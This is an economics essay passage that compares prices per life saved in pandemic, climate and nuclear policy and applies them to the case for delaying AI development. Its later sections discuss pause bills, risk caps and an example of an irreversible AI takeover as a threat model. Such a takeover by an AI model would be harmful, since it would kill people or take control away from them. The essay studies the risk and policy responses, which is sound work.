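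| Pandemic, US legal orders | $124 billion | 4,000 to 16,000 deaths | $8 to $31 million | 0.8 to 3.1 | Very high: leaves out lost schooling |
| Carbon prices | Up to $21 a tonne (world) or $68 (Europe and Central Asia) | One death per 4,434 to 9,318 tonnes | $0.09 to $0.63 million | 0.01 to 0.06 | Very high: deaths are mostly decades away |
| Nuclear, official US price | Up to $7,300 per person-rem | One death per 1,724 person-rem | $12.6 million | 1.3 | Moderate: $7 to $18 million on official range |
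| Nuclear, US plants' benchmarks | $6,600 to $105,000 per person-rem | One death per 1,724 person-rem | $11 to $181 million | 1.1 to 18 | High: some of the money saves labour |
| Nuclear, German closures | About $2 billion a year | None on balance: about 1,100 more deaths a year | None | None | High for the number of deaths, lower for the direction |
| Nuclear, Japanese shutdown | About $48 billion a year | None on balance: 320 to 1,100 more deaths a year | None | None | High: other causes also raised electricity prices |

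The highest price is about 2,000 times the lowest. Some of that gap comes from analysts' choices about whether to count foreigners and whether to discount future deaths. These choices matter most for carbon prices. But prices also vary widely where the method is the same. The American plants' benchmarks differ by a factor of 16, although the table converts them all with the same risk figure.

The cost of pandemic orders is especially uncertain. Allen (2021), a critic of lockdowns, put their cost in Canada at between 3.6 and 282 times their benefit in life-years, depending on how many deaths they prevented. *Vaccinations versus Lockdowns to Prevent COVID-19 Mortality* gives a narrower range for Israel. It estimates that the first lockdown prevented 1,022 deaths and the second 1,970, at a cost of $4 million to $13 million per death prevented (in 2025 dollars). This overlaps with the lower part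 of the American range.

Nuclear plants pay the most per life saved and carbon prices imply the lowest spending, even though the nuclear case has the smallest expected harm of the three. An extra 0.1 rem a year for 14,000 nuclear workers would be expected to cause less than one death a year. By contrast, Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, and 2°C of warming causes about 100,000 extra deaths a year on Bressler's curve.

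The price is high partly because an operator who has already installed the cheap shielding has only expensive options left, so a high price can be a sign of past success. But this doesn't explain why companies keep paying it when governments turn down much cheaper ways to save lives elsewhere.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. In the late 1970s they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and community club, and risk experts to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The participants also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, and whether people can think about it calmly. Later work covered more hazards and produced more than 50,000 ratings.

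The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together. Slovic's review, *Perception of risk* (1987), describes two main factors. Hazards score high on "dread" if they seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on "unknown" if they are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly people wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed expected yearly deaths more closely. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th.

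The German closures fit this explanation well. Suppose voters thought only about a reactor accident and ignored the deaths from coal. Together, the eight reactors closed in 2011 might have had one very large accident in 1,000 years. If it killed 1,360 people, about the toll of the Fukushima evacuation and radiation, closing the reactors would avoid about 1.4 deaths a year, at about $1.5 billion per death avoided. Subtracting the avoided property damage would lower that cost but leave it far above every price in the table.

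Covid-19 fits less well, because governments facing the same new, frightening and hard-to-control virus in early 2020 acted very differently. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* estimated how many lives each country would have saved or lost by locking down three days earlier or later, and compared this with the output at stake. The University of Exeter reports that the implied price per life was $1.03 million in Germany, $6.7 million in South Korea, $11.6 million in New Zealand, and about a tenth of Germany's figure in Britain. The method assumes that each extra day of lockdown costs the same share of output. A country that acts early also has fewer deaths left to prevent, which raises its implied price. Even so, differences in dread are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap between Britain and New Zealand.

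Dread also can't explain high spending on dangers that hardly anyone has heard of. At American plants that refine phosphorus, for example, controlling radioactive emissions cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, according to the free-market think tank NCPA.

### Distance, visibility, payment and duration

People may spend less on victims who are far away or not yet born. Carbon prices fit this pattern, since most of the deaths they prevent are decades away and in other countries. Treatment for kidney failure also fits, because the patients are known by name. NRC's *Value of Public Health and Safety Actions and Radiation Dose Avoided*, a 1994 survey of what American safety measures cost, puts hospital dialysis at $2.6 million per life in 1990 dollars, compared with a median of $0.37 million for health care measures. But the German closures don't fit, because coal smoke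 was killing people within months and often nearby, while the reactor accident might never have happened. The plants' benchmarks don't fit either, because cancers from low doses appear years later and nobody can tell which ones radiation caused.

Governments may also pay more when voters can't easily see the cost. A carbon tax raises fuel prices directly, and most governments keep it low, while some have spent far more per tonne on solar subsidies, whose cost is spread across tax or electricity bills. Nuclear safety rules also fit, because their cost is hidden in the price of power. Pandemic orders clearly don't fit, because everyone could see the closed schools and restaurants, yet governments imposed orders that may have cost more per life saved than the VSL. Japanese households could also see their electricity bills rise while the reactors stood idle.

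It may also matter who pays. NRC's survey suggests that spending is less objectionable when society pays than when the person at risk does. Removing radon from homes with moderate levels cost about $0.7 million per life saved, but householders usually had to pay, and many chose not to. The government paid up to $490 million per life saved to dispose of high-level waste from weapons production. Both measures protect people from radiation, so the difference isn't due to the type of injury. But carbon prices are the lowest in the table, even though their cost is spread over everyone who uses fossil fuel.

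Finally, people may accept a large sacrifice if they expect it to end soon. In spring 2020 many governments announced restrictions for a few weeks at a time, and it is hard to imagine voters agreeing to them for 30 years. Carbon prices, which governments expect to keep for decades, also fit this pattern. Nuclear rules don't fit it, because they are permanent and some cost more per life saved than any lockdown. Germany's nuclear plant closures were also permanent, and most Germans supported them.

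With so few cases, almost any combination of these explanations could be made to fit. The way agencies write their rules may explain more of the high prices than public attitudes do. NRC's survey describes a review by Travis and colleagues of American regulations on cancer-causing chemicals. When a person's lifetime risk of cancer exceeded about 4 in 1,000, agencies regulated the chemical whatever the cost. Below that level, they generally regulated it only if the cost was under $2 million per life saved. Later data didn't always follow this pattern, but it resembles the American nuclear rules, under which regulators consider cost only once a plant provides adequate protection. An agency that starts from a limit on each person's risk will sometimes accept an enormous cost per life saved, particularly when few people face the risk.

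### Why unequal prices waste lives, and when they may be justified

If all lives count equally, a society that pays more to save a life in one place than in another could save more people with the same money. Suppose a reactor operator spends $100 million on a precaution that avoids one expected death, while removing radon from homes saves a life for $1.7 million (the $0.7 million above, converted to 2025 dollars). Moving the money from the reactor to the homes would cause one expected death and prevent about 59. Moving more money would continue to save lives on balance until the next life costs the same to save in both places. The comparison therefore requires marginal prices, but some of the prices in the table are averages.

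*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* suggests that such opportunities were common in the United States. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per life-year gained, and the median injury-prevention measure cost $48,000. A typical control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million per life-year, enough to gain nearly 150 life-years through medicine.

The money does have to reach the cheaper measure. If an American plant buys less shielding, its owners or customers keep the savings, and nobody has to spend them on reducing radon. The cheaper measure must also exist at the time. Israel's main vaccination campaign prevented 4,750 deaths at about $61,000 each, a small fraction of what its lockdowns cost per death prevented. But no vaccine was available when the first lockdown began, so the low cost of vaccination doesn't show that the lockdown was wasteful.

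Some people disagree that society should simply save as many lives as possible. They may think it unfair for a few workers to bear most of a risk, even if protecting them costs more than protecting a larger group from tiny risks. Several nuclear operators openly use this reasoning. According to Andresz and colleagues, the French company EDF values avoiding a unit of radiation dose at €650 for workers with low yearly doses and €1,800 for those near the top of its range. Under the linear model, each unit causes the same expected harm, so the higher value reflects concern for the person at greater risk.

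The same principle would justify less spending where everyone's dose is very small. The Czech regulator follows it, valuing each unit of dose avoided at only €19 for workers who receive less than a tenth of the dose limit. At 1,724 person-rem per death, that comes to about €330,000 per life saved. Concern for highly exposed workers therefore can't justify spending heavily to reduce doses that are already tiny.

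A government may also be justified in spending more to protect people who never agreed to a risk or to avoid a disaster that would leave a region unable to recover, and in spending less per death when the victims have few years left to live. In 1993, British radiation advisers wrote such concerns into a formula that multiplied the value of an avoided dose by at most about 13, far less than the 2,000-fold difference between the table's highest and lowest prices.

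The rest of the gap can disappear if a government counts only its own citizens' deaths and discounts future ones. Doing both raises Europe's carbon price from $300,000 to $32 million per life saved, more than many American plants will pay to avoid a death from radiation. Most economists would defend some discounting, but giving no weight to foreigners' lives is much harder to defend, especially when European emissions help to kill them.

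## When a past choice is not evidence of an acceptable one

Even a perfectly measured price shows only what a society did. To treat it as a guide to what is acceptable, an analyst has to believe five things about the society that paid it:

1. It knew roughly what it was giving up.
2. It knew roughly how much risk it was removing.
3. It chose freely among real alternatives.
4. It would endorse the choice on reflection.
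5. The new case resembles the old one.

### What governments knew

In early 2020 British ministers poorly understood both the danger of Covid-19 and the harm that stopping it would cause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because the health department had given misleading assurances and many people believed the country was well prepared for a pandemic. When they ordered a lockdown, they had not looked hard enough at its economic and social effects, including what closing schools would do to children. None of them had a strategy for ending it, so they could not know how long it would last or how much it would cost.

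By late March, ministers had forecasts of hundreds of thousands of deaths. We can fairly infer that they preferred a large, unknown cost to a large, uncertain number of deaths. But they never weighed and accepted a price such as £370,000 per life, which nobody could calculate until later.

Europe's carbon prices and Germany's nuclear closures don't reflect an informed view of the risk. The designers of the carbon market had no estimate of deaths per tonne of emissions, and many Germans didn't know about the deaths from coal smoke.

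The American price for avoided radiation adds no new information about what Americans will accept from reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes both the value of a statistical life and the cancer risk it uses to calculate the price, but it took the value of a statistical life from research on other decisions, such as which jobs people take. An analyst who cites the official price alongside the wage studies is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

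### What choices they had

The Inquiry concluded that if the British governments had introduced restrictions before 16 March, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Someone who pays an emergency plumber £500 at midnight would rather pay than let the house flood, but he hasn't agreed that £500 is a reasonable price for plumbing. Similarly, the cost of the lockdown shows at most what Britain would pay once the cheaper options had gone.

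Climate policy limits the choice differently, because one country can decide how much it emits but not how much the world warms. American nuclear law removes the choice wherever "adequate protection" is at stake, so a plant may spend an enormous sum per life saved even though nobody judged the safety worth the money.

Germany had more freedom, because it could have kept its reactors running and closed coal plants first, and it had years to reverse the decision.

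### Asking people directly

Starr argued that society had reached what *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, calls an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit. If he was right, people should be broadly content with the risks around them. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs published a test of this, using questionnaires instead of accident statistics. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about the same 30 activities and technologies that Slovic used in his work on dread. The members judged the present risk of each, its benefit to society, and the level of risk that would be acceptable.

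The participants generally thought that current risks were too high. The risk they saw in an activity also had little systematic relationship to the benefit they saw in it, so there was no sign of the balance Starr had described. But the levels of risk they called acceptable were higher for more beneficial activities. Starr was therefore right that people will trade risk for benefit, but these participants did not think society's current trade-offs were acceptable.

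Later surveys also found that people thought most current risks were too high. The surveys gave less support to Starr's emphasis on whether a risk is voluntary. According to Slovic and colleagues, familiarity, control, fairness, scientific knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also mattered.

If the participants were right, prices inferred from behaviour are too low, because society should have bought more safety than it did. But 76 members of one organisation are a small and unusual sample, and they didn't have to pay for the extra safety they wanted. Some people may also see no trade-off between benefit and safety. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study by Tiemann and Tiemann that identified a group of "polarized" respondents, who thought that highly beneficial activities carried little risk and risky ones brought little benefit. If a person believes nuclear power is useless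 and deadly, her vote to close a reactor doesn't show how much cheap electricity she would give up for safety.

Other researchers doubted that surveys were any better than Starr's method. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that surveys ignore the social processes that determine what a society fears. Kerry Thomas and Harry Otway, who had earlier recalculated Starr's curves, argued that disputes about risk are often about who has the right to decide and who bears the harm. On that view, people might accept a risk from an institution they trust and reject the same risk from one they don't, so no single number, whether inferred from behaviour or from surveys, would describe what they find acceptable.

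### Which decisions people came to regret

A survey taken after the Fukushima accident found that 82 per cent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. By March 2026, according to SINUS-Institut's *40 Jahre Tschernobyl* (2026), 53 per cent of the 1,944 people polled thought leaving nuclear power had been wrong and 40 per cent thought it had been right. Any difference in how the two surveys worded their questions is unlikely to explain such a large change.

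Politicians have changed their minds too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was a minister in Angela Merkel's government in 2011, when it decided on the closures. In March 2026 she called Europe's turn away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake", according to Bloomberg's *EU Made ‘Mistake’ in Phasing Out Nuclear, Von Der Leyen Says* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has used almost the same words about Germany's decision, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout*.

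Part of this is hindsight. Merz complained of expensive energy and too little generating capacity. Von der Leyen stressed Europe's dependence on imported fuel during a crisis in the Middle East, according to World Nuclear News' *Von der Leyen*. A government in 2011 could not have foreseen the energy markets of 2026, so these problems don't show that its decision was unreasonable. But German officials could have estimated the deaths from coal smoke before closing the first reactor.

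Germany has not reversed its nuclear phase-out, despite regret over it. In March Merz said he regretted the phase-out but called it "irreversible". Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that members of his own party and nuclear experts disagreed. In May every other party on the parliament's economic affairs committee voted to reject a motion on nuclear power from the far-right AfD, according to a committee report of the Bundestag (2026). The public isn't pressing hard for new reactors either. When the pollsters asked which energy sources Germany should use in future and allowed several answers, 62 per cent chose solar power and 39 per cent nuclear. A policy can remain in place for years after most people have concluded that it was a mistake, because undoing it would cost more than never having started. Its survival is therefore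 weak evidence that people accept its cost.

It is also hard to say what "Germany" thinks on reflection, because views differ by party and age. Ninety per cent of AfD voters thought the phase-out was wrong, as did 63 per cent of those who voted for Merz's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, but only 32 per cent of Social Democrats and 13 per cent of Greens agreed. Among people under 30, 38 per cent thought it was wrong, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 70 or over. In Austria, which does without nuclear power, 76 per cent thought their country was right to do so.

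Merz and von der Leyen think that their countries gave up too much, but British regrets about Covid-19 are mostly about doing too little. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, summed up the governments' response as "too little, too late" and thinks that Britain should have accepted restrictions sooner. Yet she also criticised governments for neglecting the effects on schoolchildren, which suggests that some restrictions may have gone too far. A commentary in UnHerd went further, calling the Inquiry's conclusion predictable and objecting that the Inquiry, which cost more than £200 million, had been unwilling even to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

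American climate policy has changed direction without a comparable assessment. Regulators lost their official value for a tonne of carbon in 2025 because a new president took office, not because an inquiry had found the old value too high. Such a reversal reflects an election result, and the next government may undo it.

These second thoughts don't justify adjusting all past prices in the same direction. In each case, an analyst has to ask which part of the decision people regret and whether they could have known better at the time.

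### Why past prices may be too low

People harmed by a decision often have no say in it. Most of the people carbon emissions will kill live in other countries or have not been born, so Europe's carbon price isn't evidence of what they would accept. Governments spend far more on present voters than on anyone who will live after them, though they do make some provision for the future, such as designing nuclear waste stores to last for centuries.

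Countries also do less to prevent harm because each gains from the others' efforts. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries that consider only their own interests, and a tonne of emissions does $100 of damage, spread evenly among them. Each country will pay up to $5 to avoid a tonne, but all 20 would be better off under a treaty that made each pay up to $100. Their behaviour before the treaty would therefore understate the value they put on protection by a factor of 20.

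A stranger explanation is that fear of extinction makes people less willing to pay for the future. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, start from the ordinary fact that people who may die soon have less reason to save. In their model, each person has a probability m of dying in any year, and humanity as a whole has a probability M of dying out. To someone who cares only about her own consumption, a benefit t years away is worth

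(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − M)ᵗ

of what it would be worth today. It makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else.

The risk of extinction matters a great deal to someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself. If births exactly replace deaths, some of her family will be alive to enjoy a future benefit after she dies, so her own death no longer reduces its value. Extinction still does, because it would kill her descendants too. The weight on a benefit t years away therefore becomes (1 − M)ᵗ, where M is the annual risk of extinction. If she believes extinction is likely, she will be impatient despite her altruism.

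A benefit 30 years away counts for 97 per cent of its full value if M is 0.1 per cent a year, but only 55 per cent if M is 2 per cent. A flood barrier that costs $70 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in 30 years is therefore worth building at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it. Their model uses the probabilities people believe, so convincing the public of the danger could make people less willing to pay for protection.

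They allow one exception. People who believe a particular measure will work can support it while lowering their estimate of M. This exception is large, since anyone who proposes a safety policy will claim that it works.

The same formula gives the value of such a measure. If the population and each person's welfare stay constant, humanity can expect 1 ÷ M more years, which is 1,000 years when M is 0.1 per cent and 50 years when it is 2 per cent. Removing all the risk for a single year adds exactly one expected year in either case. But doing so removes 20 times as much risk at 2 per cent, so each percentage point removed is worth half a year of humanity's welfare, compared with ten years at 0.1 per cent. If the risk stays high, people who survive this year's threat will probably fall victim to a later one, so there is less future to protect.

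The paradox depends heavily on the model's assumption that M never changes. If the danger is temporary, with M at 2 per cent this year and 0.1 per cent in every later year, removing a percentage point this year is again worth ten years of welfare, because survivors can expect a long future.

The paradox also explains little about past spending. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians mostly behave as if the risk of extinction were about zero. If so, fear of extinction can't have made them impatient. Few people expected Covid-19 or a reactor accident to end humanity, and most carbon prices are low for more ordinary reasons. Some of the impatience in the model is also sensible, because a flood barrier protects nobody once humanity is extinct. The paradox is better read as a warning about how people may respond to a danger they believe could kill everyone than as a reason to revise the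 prices they paid in the past.

### Why past prices may be too high

Fear can push spending well beyond what the expected deaths would justify. Some analysts try to account for this by assuming that an accident's social impact grows as Nᵅ, where N is the number of deaths and α is greater than 1. If α is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula would work, because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That accident had an enormous effect on the American nuclear industry, though it killed nobody at the time and was expected to cause few cancers if any. The formula would give it an impact near zero for any value of α.

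People may treat an accident as information about what could go wrong later. A small accident in a poorly understood technology may then rightly cause more alarm than a train crash that kills 50 people, because one more crash reveals little new about the risks of trains. Other fears have less to do with evidence. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky speculated that people oppose nuclear power partly because it resembles nuclear war. Money spent to relieve that fear buys no protection against war, so it would be a mistake to divide it by the deaths avoided and treat the result as a price for safety.

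Germany's 2011 decision to close its nuclear reactors was probably a mixture of learning and fear. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives, then unexpectedly reversed that decision right after Fukushima (Shelton, DW). The same government had thus endorsed two opposite trade-offs for the same reactors. Fukushima was the second very large nuclear accident since the mid-1980s, so doubling the estimated risk would have been reasonable, but even the doubled risk would not have justified the cost of the closures.

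Regulators have their own reasons for caution, since voters blame them for an accident but seldom for a delay. But they can also face pressure to be less cautious before an accident, when an industry may complain loudly about every precaution and hardly anyone demands more. The low sea wall at Fukushima and Britain's slow response in early 2020 both suggest that governments can spend too little before a disaster and too much after it. How much a government spends to reduce a risk may therefore depend as much on when it decides as on the size of the risk.

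### What a past price is still good for

A past price can set the standard for an acceptable risk only if all five conditions hold, and none of the three cases meets all five. Weaker uses of a past price require fewer conditions.

A price can bound the value a government puts on a life if the government knew roughly what it was paying and getting, and had a real choice. The bound holds even if the government later regrets the decision, because it describes how much the government valued a life at the time, not how much it should have. Few of the prices from the pandemic or climate policy can be used even in this way, because hardly anyone knew how many deaths the policies would prevent.

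Past spending can also reveal inconsistent policies, whether or not the decisions behind it were wise. If a government requires far more spending to prevent a death from radiation than to prevent one from smoke, it has to justify the gap or change one of the two policies. The comparison can't show which one to change, and an opponent of nuclear safety rules will choose differently from a campaigner for clean air.

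Finally, past choices can help to forecast what the public will tolerate, even if those choices were uninformed or unwise, because voters can make the same mistake twice. But the new case has to resemble the old one in the ways that drive people's reactions, and resemblance is hard to judge. A forecast of what Americans would pay to slow a pandemic would have been far too low if it were based on European carbon prices, since the stay-at-home orders cost at least 12 times as much per life. Even among countries facing the same virus, the implied price per life varied about a hundredfold. The German record suggests that the public may overwhelmingly support a costly restriction just after a disaster and mostly regret it 15 years later.

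## Applying past prices to a delay of AI

An analyst can use the prices from the pandemic, climate policy and nuclear safety to work out how far a delay of AI would have to lower the risk of catastrophe to match what societies have bought with the same money in those areas. The required reduction depends on what the delay stops and for how long. An analyst can't tell from these prices how much risk from AI is acceptable.

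### What current proposals would delay

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause in the development of more capable AI models. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, the pause would last until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The length of the pause, and therefore its cost, would depend on how quickly the government can set up the agency.

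The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence. The term usually means AI that surpasses human reasoning, but the bill also covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models may already do. A ban this broad could reduce growth much more than a ban on superintelligence in the usual sense.

A cap on risk would let companies carry on as long as independent assessors judge the risk low enough. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of less than 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. But a monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, their combined risk would be about 42 per cent over 18 months and 60 per cent over 30 months.

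Another approach is to limit how fast AI improves. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, by two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, do this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

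These proposals would leave most existing AI in use. Casar said his bill would not pause all AI systems. Under the simplest pause that AI Futures Project describes, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. The cost of a delay is therefore only the output that newer models would have added.

### The break-even formula

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the size of the population cancels out of the break-even calculation:

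required fall in probability = cost of the delay per person ÷ price per life

If the catastrophe would kill only a fraction f of the population, the required fall in risk has to be divided by f. Forecasters often estimate the risk of an AI takeover, which some people might survive. If a takeover would kill half the population, the required fall is twice as large, unless the analyst also puts a value on the survivors' loss of control over their future.

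Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, and a delay would make this boost start a year later. The extra percentage point is chosen for easy arithmetic and isn't a forecast. In each of the first ten years, output is about 1 per cent lower than it would have been without the delay, and in the eleventh it catches up. The losses add up to about 10 per cent of one year's output, or $8,500 per American. Discounting at 3 per cent hardly changes the total, because the economy would also have grown by 3 per cent a year.

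A delay that costs $8,500 per person, or 10 per cent of output, must lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile at $10 million per life. At Jones's unadjusted Covid price of 4 per cent of output for a 0.3 per cent risk (about $1.1 million per life), it must lower the probability by 0.75 points. At the world's average carbon price, which works out at $93,000 per life, it must lower it by about 9 points.

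The less a society paid per life saved, the more a delay of AI must reduce risk to be as good value. At the highest price, $181 million per life for American nuclear plants, the risk would have to fall by only 0.005 points. Past prices differ by a factor of roughly 2,000, so the required fall in risk does too. But past prices are at most lower bounds on what people would pay for safety, so the 9 points are best read as an upper limit on the required fall.

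These figures are for Americans alone. Losing a tenth of a year's world output would cost nearly $1,400 per person. At $10 million per life everywhere, the required fall in risk would be about a sixth of the American figure. If the price per life were lower in poorer countries in proportion to their incomes, the required fall would be the same as for the United States.

### How the bar rises with growth

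Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to add much more than 1 percentage point to growth. The table shows the losses if it adds 4 or 10 points for ten years. The last row covers a century-long ban, under which a boost of 1 point never arrives and output ends up about 9 per cent lower permanently. All losses are discounted at 3 per cent.

| What the policy delays | Loss, as a share of a year's output | Loss per American | Required fall at $10 million per life | At the Covid price | At the carbon price |
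|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 extra point of growth, by one year | 10% | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 0.75 points | 9 points |
| 4 extra points, by one year | 44% | $37,000 | 0.37 | 3.3 | 40 |
| 10 extra points, by one year | 146% | $124,000 | 1.2 | 11 | Impossible |
| 1 extra point, for a century | 606% | $515,000 | 5.2 | 45 | Impossible |

"Impossible" in the table means that the required fall in risk is more than 100 percentage points, so even removing a certain catastrophe would not match the price. The loss from a delay rises more than proportionally with AI's boost to growth, because growth compounds. The loss also depends on how long the boost lasts. If AI permanently added 1 percentage point to growth, a one-year delay would leave the economy 1 per cent smaller in every later year. Over a century, both the loss and the required fall in risk would be about ten times those in the first row.

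### Lives lost by waiting

A delay could also cause deaths directly, by postponing medical advances. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, equal to 0.08 per cent of the world's population. The total is the same if the benefits build up slowly. If AI prevents 1 per cent of deaths in its first year, 2 per cent in its second, and so on up to 10 per cent, a year's delay lowers the share prevented by one percentage point in each of ten years, which adds up to a tenth of one year's deaths.

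To make up for those deaths, the delay must lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 0.08 percentage points. This figure doesn't depend on the price per life, because it compares lives with lives. At $10 million per life, adding it almost doubles the reduction required for the smallest growth effect, from 0.085 points to about 0.16. It adds little to the 9 points required at the carbon price.

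Counting life-years instead of lives makes a delay easier to justify, because most people who die in a given year are old. If the people AI would save each gained ten more years, a year's delay would lose 62 million life-years. Bostrom estimates that people now alive have an average of about 40 years left, so a catastrophe that killed 8.2 billion people would lose about 330 billion life-years. The delay would need to lower the probability of that catastrophe by only 0.02 percentage points to make up for the life-years lost by waiting.

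The lower figure no longer holds if AI would stop people from ageing. Each person who died during the delay would then lose far more than ten years of life, but so would everyone who died in a catastrophe. If people in both groups would lose the same number of years, the delay would again have to remove 0.08 points of risk. If AI would also prevent nearly all deaths rather than a tenth of them, the delay would have to remove almost 0.8 points.

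Counting life-years also changes what the Covid price implies. Hall and colleagues estimate that the average victim would have lived another 14.5 years, which puts the benchmark price at about $78,000 per year of life. At that rate, a person with 40 years left is worth $3.1 million, and a delay would have to lower the risk by 0.27 percentage points, instead of 0.75, to justify the loss of $8,500. The requirement at $10 million per life barely changes, because that value was estimated from the wages of workers who also had about 40 years left.

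### Comparing the bar with estimates of the risk

The AI Futures Project gives an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible takeover. A cap on risk lowers that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. This fall of about 35 percentage points would far exceed every threshold in the table's first row, even the one based on the carbon price.

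The growth assumption has to match the risk assumption. In the same example, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every task in 18 months. Anyone who expects that should also expect AI to add more than 1 point to growth. Even if it added 10 points, a 35-point fall in risk would be enough to justify the delay at $10 million per life and at the Covid price.

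Others think the danger is much smaller. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate of 25 per cent by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. If a year's delay cut these risks by nearly half, as in the example, a risk of 10 per cent would fall by about 5 points and a risk of 5 per cent by a little over 2. At $10 million per life, either fall would still justify every one-year delay in the table. At the Covid price, the smaller fall would justify a one-year delay only if AI added about 1 point to growth.

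At the American value of a statistical life, disagreement about whether AI poses a 5 or a 75 per cent risk therefore matters much less than whether a year's delay would remove nearly half of that risk. That proportion is also a judgement, and the three precedents cannot confirm it.

### Extinction and very large risks

A pandemic or a reactor accident leaves almost everyone alive to have children, so the past prices don't include any value for people who would never be born. Human extinction would prevent all later generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, with as many births each century as there are people alive now. Extinction would then take or prevent 11 times as many lives as the formula counts, and the first row's requirement of 0.085 points would fall to less than 0.008.

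The precedents can't settle whether to count future people, because that is a dispute in ethics. Someone who cares only about people already alive will leave the bar where it is, as Bostrom does in an analysis that deliberately sets future generations aside. Those who count future people equally will accept a very expensive delay for a tiny fall in the risk of extinction. But this argument applies only to extinction or an equally permanent loss, not to a disaster from which humanity would recover.

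Prices for small risks may also be wrong for large ones. At $10 million per life, a fall of 35 percentage points in the risk of death would be worth $3.5 million to each American, or 41 years of output per person, which is more than most people could pay. The break-even calculation mostly avoids this problem because it starts from a cost people can afford and finds the smallest reduction in risk that would justify it. The usual value of a statistical life is a reasonable guide when that reduction is a fraction of a point, but not when it is 11 or 40 points.

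Hall and colleagues corrected for this in their work on Covid. If Americans bore the whole loss in one year, the same correction would raise the requirement at $10 million per life from 0.085 to about 0.094 points in the first row, and from 0.37 to about 0.67 in the second. The true increases would be smaller, because the losses are spread over ten years.

The correction assumes that people must pay to be protected. If developers instead needed the consent of everyone they put at risk, the right figure would be the compensation people demand. That has no upper limit, because some people would not accept a 5 per cent chance of death for any sum. On that view, AI's developers would have to show that the risk is small before going ahead, however much growth they promised.

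### Whether the time makes AI safer

Lowering the water in a reservoir makes it safer immediately, but waiting a year before building a more capable AI makes it safer only if somebody uses the year to learn how to control it. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and a regulator who doesn't know this can't promise both a low risk and a short delay.

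At $10 million per life and with the smallest growth effect, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by at least 0.16 percentage points to be worthwhile, once the deaths from waiting are included. That is about a sixtieth of the risk if AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and about a sixth if the chance is 1 per cent. If the chance is below 0.16 per cent, a one-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

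How companies use the time depends on the rules. A pause that makes them use all their computing power for customers leaves none for safety experiments. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that in the longer run companies should have to use, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Because the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable, companies would also have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly wanted to get ahead would have to share its discoveries with its competitors.

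Delaying AI by a year has some value even if AI stays exactly as dangerous, because any catastrophe would happen a year later. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the delay gives each person an expected tenth of a year of life. At $250,000 per year of life ($10 million spread over 40 years), that is worth $25,000, well above the $8,500 loss of output. The delay's benefits would exceed its losses, including the lives lost by waiting, at any risk above about 4 per cent. That threshold would rise to about 50 per cent if AI added 10 percentage points to growth.

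This benefit doesn't help future generations, who need the risk to fall and not just to arrive later. The same reasoning would also justify another year's delay at the end of every year. A supporter of a temporary pause therefore needs a reason to think AI would be safer afterward.

### Rivals and unused computing power

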